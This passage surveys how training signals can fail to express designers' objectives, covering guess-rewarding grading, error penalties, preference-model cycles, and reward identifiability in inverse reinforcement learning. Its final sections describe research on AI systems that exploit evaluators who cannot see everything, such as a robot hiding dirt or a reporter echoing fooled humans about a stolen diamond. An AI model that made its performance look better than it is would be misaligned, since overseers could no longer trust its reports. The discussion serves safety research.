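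They prove similar results for predictions of numbers. But the first condition doesn't rule out as much as they claim. With two possible outcomes, a designer can average the reported probabilities and apply the Brier score to that average. This loss meets the first condition, and no report does better than the honest one. But it doesn't help the designer, because it ignores the spread and gives both beliefs about the coin the same score.

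Some losses that researchers have used reward false certainty instead of scoring both reports equally. One averages an ordinary loss over every probability in the reported distribution. With squared error, reporting that the coin is certainly fair gives a loss of 0.25 per toss, while reporting that it has either two heads or two tails gives an average loss of 0.5. A model that holds the second belief therefore gets a lower loss by claiming to be certain that the coin is fair. Adding a penalty for confident reports makes the best report more spread out, but it is still the same for both beliefs.

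Tossing the same coin twice would help distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands on the same side, because the fair coin's results would match only half the time. Ordinary training data rarely contain such pairs. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a model can learn this kind of uncertainty only by starting from a prior belief, which then affects how uncertain the model appears.

### Grading that rewards guessing

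Designers of language models often want a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. A common grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering scores q on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining whenever q is above zero.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never optimal when a grader scores it the same as a wrong answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading a guess scores better on average than no answer.

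No grader of this kind can express "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". A designer can express it by adding a penalty for errors. To set the threshold at t, she deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering earns an average of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence q is above the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for 0.75.) At the 0.75 threshold, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

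Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Benchmarks affect behaviour because developers use them to choose between models and use some as training signals. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earns nothing for declining to answer.

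A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows the score after deducting a point for each error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
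| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

They also tested a way to reduce errors on four frontier models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no grading rule in the prompt, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 with a one-point penalty per error. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. But stating the rule didn't make the models well calibrated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, worse than if they had abstained on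 every question.

It is less clear how much of the guessing comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to both a lack of knowledge and a lack of reward for abstaining, but don't separate the two experimentally. Models also don't always guess when they can. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, although nobody had given it a threshold.

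### Training with a penalty for errors

A penalty for errors expresses the goal correctly for a model that maximises its expected score, but training may not produce such a model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty can instead teach a model to refuse everything. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer hard questions, and because the same parameters control its behaviour on easy ones, it stops answering those too. Once it almost never answers, it hardly ever earns a reward for answering. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't help, because its pull towards answering fades at the same rate as the reward's.

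The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracked 500 held-out easy questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, though it still got 94–97% right when forced to respond. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

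Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and report its confidence, then discarding low-confidence answers after training. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence report with a bonus for being right. The bonus matters because a model can get an excellent Brier score by giving wrong answers with low confidence. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 has no error. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained on the Brier score alone fell from 9% accuracy before training to zero after it.

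The penalty can also disappear inside the training algorithm. An earlier project stated a different confidence threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model behaved the same way at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to GRPO, a popular method that samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9, but GRPO turns both pairs into 1 and −1. GRPO preserves the size of the penalty only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

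He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which keeps training stable without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This shows that one model can learn to respond to different thresholds, though 81% is below the 90% requested. On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points.

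Unlike the model trained by Che and colleagues, this one didn't collapse, perhaps because many of its prompts carried low penalties. Other training setups have also worked. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance. But the original reward would have passed an expressibility check even in the runs where GRPO erased the penalty. A designer therefore also needs to check the rewards after the training algorithm has rescaled them.

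### Preference models and cycles

For tasks with no answer key, such as writing a good summary, designers usually train on the scores of a preference model. They fit the most common kind, *Bradley–Terry*, to people's comparisons between pairs of responses. It gives each response a single score r and sets the probability that someone prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.69 gives two-thirds.

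Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these figures, A's score would have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's. This is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero.

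If people compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, since each wins half its comparisons. The preference model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the correct probability of two-thirds, so a designer could easily mistake the pattern for noise. These scores don't train the language model to favour any of the three responses, although every person has a clear favourite.

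The Bradley–Terry model can also fit badly when preferences don't form a cycle. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C, it predicts that four-fifths prefer A to C. If the true figure is also two-thirds, a single score can still rank the responses correctly, but the model gets the strength of the preferences wrong. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) attributes poor fit to a cyclical component in the data, which makes the preferences form a cycle only if it outweighs the rest.

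### Hidden context

People may disagree about which option is better because of information missing from the preference model's input, such as their values or how much they know about the subject. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call this information *hidden context*. They prove that standard preference learning combines the conflicting judgments by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option a voter ranks below it.

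For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A response gets two points for a first place and one for a second.

| Response | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, although most people prefer A to B. If the designer removes C, which nobody ranks first, A wins 60 to 40. The preference model's choice between A and B therefore depends on which other responses the designer included.

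People can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.8 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests people are judging the response by different standards. In their experiments, this method detected hidden context and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

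Hidden context can be impossible to recover from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half of all people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though B is now the first choice of half the people instead of nobody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise data can't identify such groups, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

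Ge, Halpern and colleagues (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024) study preference models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They assume that each person's preferences also follow a weighted sum of these features, and call the problem of combining those preferences *linear social choice*. They show that Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar models fail basic requirements from voting theory. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the requirements they examine include *Pareto optimality*, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the model should score the preferred response higher.

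When a preference model violates Pareto optimality, the cause is the fitting method rather than the signal class. Any one person's weights would satisfy the requirement, because they give the same ranking as everyone else's wherever people are unanimous. The class therefore contains a suitable preference model, but fitting by Bradley–Terry can select a different one. A designer can fix this by changing the fitting method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that still uses weighted sums but violates Pareto optimality and a majority-rule requirement less often than Bradley–Terry.

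### Checks on preference data

A designer can look for these problems before training a language model on the preference model's scores. The simplest check is to take many sets of three responses, have people compare every pair within each set, and count the cycles. If people choose at random, comparing each pair once produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so the designer needs repeated comparisons to tell a real cycle from noise. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a formal test of whether majority preferences are free of cycles. Neither method works if the data contain only two responses for each prompt.

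She can also check goodness of fit by comparing the preference model's predicted percentages with people's actual choices. In the three-group example, the gap between a prediction of 50% and the 67% in the data would be noticeable given enough comparisons, even though the overall loss looks ordinary. This check can also find a poor fit when the preferences contain no cycle.

The last check is to measure prediction errors on held-out comparisons separately for each group of people. In the Borda example, the fitted model favours B over A, which is the wrong choice for the whole 60% group, while a preference model fitted to that group alone would choose correctly. But the designer must have recorded who made each comparison and must guess which characteristics matter, because a check by age won't find a disagreement that depends on expertise.

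Most recent evidence on how often preference data fail these checks comes from language models, whose judgments developers increasingly use in place of people's. Under Bradley–Terry and similar models, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition and found significant violations for every combination of language model and dataset, so random noise around one ranking doesn't explain the choices.

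*Voting with the Graph* (2025) assumes that most cycles in AI feedback are errors rather than real preferences, and reports that filtering them out is effective. Its method could also remove valid preferences. Both views of cycles may be right for different data, because a test can reject a single ranking even if most individual cycles are mistakes. Researchers agree that cycles occur in human comparisons, but there is much less evidence on how common they are in the data used to train language models.

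### Preference models that allow cycles

If a cycle is genuine, the designer can use a preference model that doesn't reduce each response to one score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the pair (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and A's lead over B is

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), then A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 0.87. Multiplying every lead by 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities that Bradley–Terry cannot represent.

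Such a model can predict people's choices, but it doesn't provide a highest-scoring response for the language model to aim for. *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the search for a highest score with a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. In the three-group example, the solution gives each response a third of the time, since no alternative wins more than half its comparisons against this mix.

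The method can also change the result when there is no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that without cycles, one response always beats each of the others by majority vote. In the Borda example this is A, so Nash learning would choose A where Bradley–Terry chooses B. A gives 60% of people their first choice and the rest their last, while B gives 40% their first choice and the rest their second.

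## The view that behaviour and human judgments reveal too little for a test

Most of the checks so far require a statement of the intended objective, which designers seldom have. Designers usually have to infer the objective from what people do and say, such as recordings of good drivers or passengers' comparisons of two rides. Sceptics argue that too many objectives fit this evidence for designers to learn much from a check based on it.

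The standard way to infer a reward from behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means finding a reward that would make an observed policy optimal in a known environment. The person or agent who supplies the behaviour is the *demonstrator*.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave inverse reinforcement learning its first formal treatment in 2000, noticed that a constant reward is always a solution, though a useless one. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the demonstrator does. Amin and Singh (2016) report in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell responded by favouring rewards that are zero in most states and make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. This rule selects a plausible explanation but adds no evidence. A designer who asks whether some Markov reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal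 will always get the answer yes, regardless of the data.

### One environment fits every policy

Demonstrators who vary their choices reveal more about their reward, because how often they take each action is also evidence. The usual model is *entropy regularisation*, in which the agent receives a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for choosing unpredictably. Such an agent would take all actions equally often under a constant reward, so unequal frequencies rule out that reward.

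Let V(s) be the total that the agent can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus. The agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp([r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)]/λ)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Demonstrations supply the policy π but not the value function V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that for any π that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of V, exactly one reward makes π optimal with the values V.

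Suppose a man moves between his home and a café. At each step he stays or moves with equal probability, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. If V is 0 in both places, the formula gives −0.69 for all four choices, so he doesn't care where he is. If V is 0 at home and 10 at the café, the formula gives −0.69 for staying at home, −9.69 for going to the café, 0.31 for staying there and 9.31 for leaving. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, even though the second gives him a large penalty for going to the café and offsets most of it when he leaves.

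This is because an environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 unknowns are the values of V. Many popular methods implicitly treat V as constant. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the demonstrator cares only about immediate reward.

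Demonstrations in one environment can therefore never show that the class of Markov rewards is too narrow. For example, suppose a woman wants to walk all the way round a grid. She goes clockwise on some days and anticlockwise on others, with an occasional stray step. No Markov reward expresses her goal, but in each square she goes each way about half the time, and the formula turns those frequencies into a reward. An agent trained on that reward chooses its direction again in every square, so it wanders back and forth.

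### A second environment can contradict every reward

The man's two possible rewards lead to different behaviour if his environment changes. Suppose the café door jams, so that half his attempts to leave fail, but each attempt still earns the same reward. If he doesn't care where he is, he still tries to leave half the time. With the other reward, he tries about 96% of the time, because every attempt earns a reward of 9.31.

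Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two environments are often enough to identify the reward. When the environments' transitions or discount factors differ sufficiently, either no reward explains both policies or the reward is determined up to an additive constant. They focus mainly on identifying the reward, but an expressibility check relies on the case where no reward exists.

The reward must be the same in both environments, so the two formulas for it must agree:

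λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)]

Each action in each state gives one equation, and the unknowns are the values of V₁ and V₂ in each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns. With more than two actions, there are always more equations than unknowns, so the equations have no solution for most pairs of policies. Even with two actions, one condition on the policies always remains, because adding the same constant to V₁ and V₂ changes nothing, which leaves effectively one fewer unknown than equations.

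This gives the designer a test. She observes the demonstrator in two environments and tries to solve the equations. If they have no solution, she concludes that no Markov reward explains the behaviour. The test follows from the theorem, but Cao and colleagues don't propose it.

In the two-state task, the agent alternates between the states in one environment and moves to a random state at each step in another. The demonstrator usually follows policy 1-2 in the first environment and 2-1, which is just as acceptable, in the second. Her actions never affect which state comes next, so under a Markov reward only the immediate rewards could influence her choices, and she would choose the same way in both environments. Her behaviour therefore contradicts every Markov reward. If she had followed 1-2 in both environments, the test would not have detected a problem, although her goal would have been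 the same.

A pass is therefore weak evidence, and a failure isn't conclusive either. The designer only has estimates of the two policies, so the equations never hold exactly, and she has to judge whether the remaining error is larger than chance would produce. This is difficult for rare actions, because seeing an action twice rather than once in a thousand steps raises the logarithm of its estimated probability by 0.69, as much as going from 40% to 80% does. A failure could also mean that the demonstrator doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

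The test also depends on entropy regularisation. If the designer assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally, a constant reward fits her behaviour in any number of environments, as Amin and Singh note. To rule out this reward, the designer would also have to assume that the demonstrated actions are strictly better than the rest.

Demonstrations in one environment can be enough to refute a smaller signal class. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula must give the same number for every action in that state, which imposes 300 equations on the 100 values of V in the example. Another such class is rewards that stay the same over time in a task with a deadline, and Cao and colleagues note that an arbitrary policy may not fit any of them. So the sceptics' claim that demonstrations can't refute a signal class is true for the class of all Markov rewards in a single environment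 without a deadline, but not for every class a designer might use.

### When the data single out a reward

Even if some reward fits, the designer may not know which. Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that more observation can remove from ambiguity that it can't. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes behaviour, so no experiment can detect it, but this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguity comes from the choice of environment. If someone always takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path passes through a square y, an observer can't tell whether y is rewarding too. Rearranging the walls so that x is far away and y is close may show whether it is.

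Amin and Singh give an algorithm for an experimenter who can arrange the environment in any way. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state and finds them as follows:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let one action keep the agent where it is and the other move it to its partner, so that its choice reveals which state has the higher reward.
2. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, which has the highest reward. Find the state with the lowest reward in the same way.
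3. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

Each environment tests many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 30 would be enough to estimate the rewards of 1,000 states to within a thousandth of the range. Amin and Singh concede that such control over an agent's environment is unrealistic. In a more modest experiment, the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best method that used a single layout, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

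*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the condition on two environments that a computer can check. The test combines both sets of transition probabilities into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The designer can therefore find out whether two environments are enough before collecting any demonstrations. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough, if they discount the future differently.

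Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward isn't identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A farmer who enjoys sunshine may plant the same crops as one who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is harmless unless someone uses the inferred reward to train a system that can change the weather.

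These results don't establish that a suitable reward exists. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks can't be induced by any reward, but they set this problem aside by assuming that the expert is optimising a reward.

Economists have studied the same problem as *dynamic discrete choice*. They assume that people always choose what they like best, but that an unobserved random shock changes the appeal of each option from moment to moment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model and entropy regularisation predict identical behaviour when the shocks follow a standard distribution. We therefore can't tell from the data whether someone who varies her lunch has changing tastes or likes variety.

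Economists often identify the reward by fixing the value of one action in every state, for example by setting the value of buying nothing to zero. With 100 states, this gives 100 equations for the 100 unknown values of V, and they always have exactly one solution. The demonstrations can't contradict this assumption, so although it makes the reward unique, it gives a designer no more evidence that her signal class is adequate.

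### Ambiguity that matters for the use in hand

A designer may not need to know the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged, and which leave the result of using the reward unchanged. If every change that preserves the data also preserves the result, the ambiguity about the reward is harmless.

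Two especially important kinds of change are *potential shaping* and *redistribution*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a long trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so shaping shifts the return by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts. The man's two rewards for visiting the café differ in this way. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward.

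| Data, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often an entropy-regularised demonstrator takes each action | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
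| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how strong the preference is. But this works only if the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and real preference data often don't fit it. Comparisons can also contradict a signal class directly. In the two-state task, judgments about four histories ruled out every Markov reward without a second environment.

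Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough if the designer only wants an optimal policy in the environment where she collected the data. Perfect comparisons are an exception, because a reward that ranks every trajectory correctly can still rank policies wrongly when outcomes are random.

The problem is much worse if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability, and the demonstrations show that its average reward is 1. The rewards for going left and right could be 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. In a new environment where the action always leads left, its reward would be 1 in the first case and 101 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, the average reward of an action in the new environment can be any number. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so a designer who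 rules these out in advance avoids the problem.

Their framework gives a yes-or-no answer, so it treats trivial and disastrous ambiguities alike. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much error the ambiguity can cause. They collect all the rewards that fit the feedback into a *feasible set*, then choose the answer whose worst error over that set is smallest. For example, if a designer wants to know how much better one policy is than another, and the difference ranges from −1 to 5 across the feasible set, the safest estimate is 2, which can be wrong by at most 3. If more feedback narrows the range to between 1 and 5, the estimate becomes 3 and the largest possible error falls to 2. The designer can then be sure that the first policy is better, although she still doesn't know the reward.

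Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case error the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. This is a good answer to the sceptics' complaint that many rewards fit, since it shows when the differences between those rewards don't matter. It also assumes that the true reward belongs to the feasible set. If the pieces of feedback together rule out every reward, the set is empty, and the designer has found either an inexpressible objective or a mistake in how she interpreted the feedback.

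### Preferences and mistakes

All of this assumes that the designer knows how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and that preferring the simplest one doesn't help.

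They describe a person as a reward R combined with a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward can then explain every policy, because for any policy π there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

That planner is absurd, and one might expect the absurd explanations to be more complicated than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They consider three trivial explanations:

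- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person earns 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 for doing whatever π does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner in the simplest possible explanation to its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three trivial explanations. All three are therefore nearly as short as the shortest explanation. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward in the true explanation and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. By this measure, the explanation that a chess grandmaster wants to win is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to lose and always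 acts against her own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that however an agent tries to serve an unknown reward, there is some possible reward for which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. More environments don't necessarily help, because the unknown planner may behave differently in each. The two-environment test also becomes inconclusive, since a designer who finds a contradiction can always attribute it to the planner.

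One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the true explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that any reasonable language can express their few extra operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is longer than the trivial ones, because a full account of human error would contain a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and because people disagree about what counts as an error. Even without the conjecture, the problem remains, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one.

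A better reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A designer can use such assumptions too, and they don't have to be strong. If she assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one when the choice is easy, she excludes the perverse grandmaster. A check based on behaviour therefore needs an assumption about the demonstrator, and the practical question is how accurate that assumption has to be.

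Researchers have tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes 2019 work in which Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

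How accurate the model must be depends on what the designer wants from it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines three common models: perfect optimality, entropy regularisation, and *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

If the designer only wants to know which policies are optimal in the same environment, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever her other mistakes. More demanding expressibility checks need the whole ranking of policies, and for that the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about how noisy the demonstrator is. The model of perfect optimality must be exactly right for either purpose. None of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the designer is wrong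 about the discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities.

That last result requires the inferred reward to be exactly right, but Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the model can also cause large errors in the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, some rewards lead to errors of about 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of transition probabilities. Tiny errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the reward.

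Shaping explains why a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to entering a certain room, where she would then stay for good. The designer assumes a factor of 0.91. One reward that fits her indifference under this assumption gives 1,011 for entering and deducts 100 at every later step, because the deductions total 1,011 when discounted at 0.91. At the true factor of 0.9 they total only 900, so an agent trained on this reward with that factor gains 111 by entering the room, and would give up anything worth less than 111 to do so.

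This is a worst case, and an algorithm that favours small rewards would never select such an odd one. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may remove the problem, provided that the true reward is still among them. In their longer 2024 article, they also cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found in experiments that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors can shrink as the models improve. Still, the discount factor is hard to get right. Published estimates for people vary widely, and many studies suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate.

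### Facts the evaluator cannot see

Human judgments are also incomplete when the objective depends on something the evaluator can't observe. Suppose a cleaning robot can remove the dirt from a room, sweep it under the rug or leave it in plain view, and the evaluator sees only a photograph of the floor afterwards. The designer values removing the dirt at 1, hiding it at −1 and leaving it at 0. Any signal that depends only on the photograph must give removing and hiding the same score, so it can't express her objective. She can discover this before training by looking for two histories that produce the same observations but that she would rank differently.

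If she knows how the evaluator interprets the photographs, she may be able to recover more. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that the evaluator forms beliefs about what happened and judges each observation by the average return under those beliefs. If the evaluator thinks a clean-looking floor means a 90% chance of removal and a 10% chance of hiding, the judgment of that photograph reflects

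0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Unlimited comparisons with the dirty floor would reveal the 0.8, but not the separate returns for removing and hiding the dirt that produce it. The judgment would be the same if both returns were 0.8, or if the return were 0.7 for removal and 1.7 for hiding. In the second case, hiding the dirt would be the best thing to do.

Lang and colleagues give the exact condition. Let B be the table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each possible history, and let Γ be the operation that turns a reward into a return for each history. The judgments leave the return ambiguous, beyond an added constant, exactly when the set

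ker B ∩ im Γ

contains anything other than zero. The first part, ker B, contains the changes to the returns that average out to nothing under the evaluator's beliefs, such as subtracting 0.3 from removal and adding 2.7 to hiding. The second part, im Γ, contains the changes that some reward in the class could produce. A narrow signal class can therefore remove the ambiguity. If the reward for lifting the rug and sweeping dirt under it has to be the same in every episode, and the evaluator sees the robot do it openly in another episode, that judgment fixes the value of hiding.

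The designer must know B to do the calculation, but standard training assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues show that this assumption can lead an agent to make its performance look better than it is, or to waste effort on impressing the evaluator. In a 2025 follow-up, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed using the internal representations of large pretrained models to infer the evaluator's beliefs. They also analysed when ambiguity remains, and describe the proposal as preliminary.

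A related problem arises when the AI system itself has the missing information. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, called it *eliciting latent knowledge* in a 2021 report. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the AI's internal calculations might still represent the theft. The designers want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

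The designers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the AI knows into honest answers. Another gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they score equally throughout training. They differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the designers need the reporter. If people were fooled and gave some wrong training answers, the reporter that imitates people scores higher than the honest one.

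When the training answers are correct, this is a failure of identification, because the honest reporter ties with others for the best score. If the answers include people's mistakes, the wrong reporter scores higher than the honest one. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties that might favour the honest reporter, such as penalties on complexity, but for each they found a conceivable situation in which it could fail.

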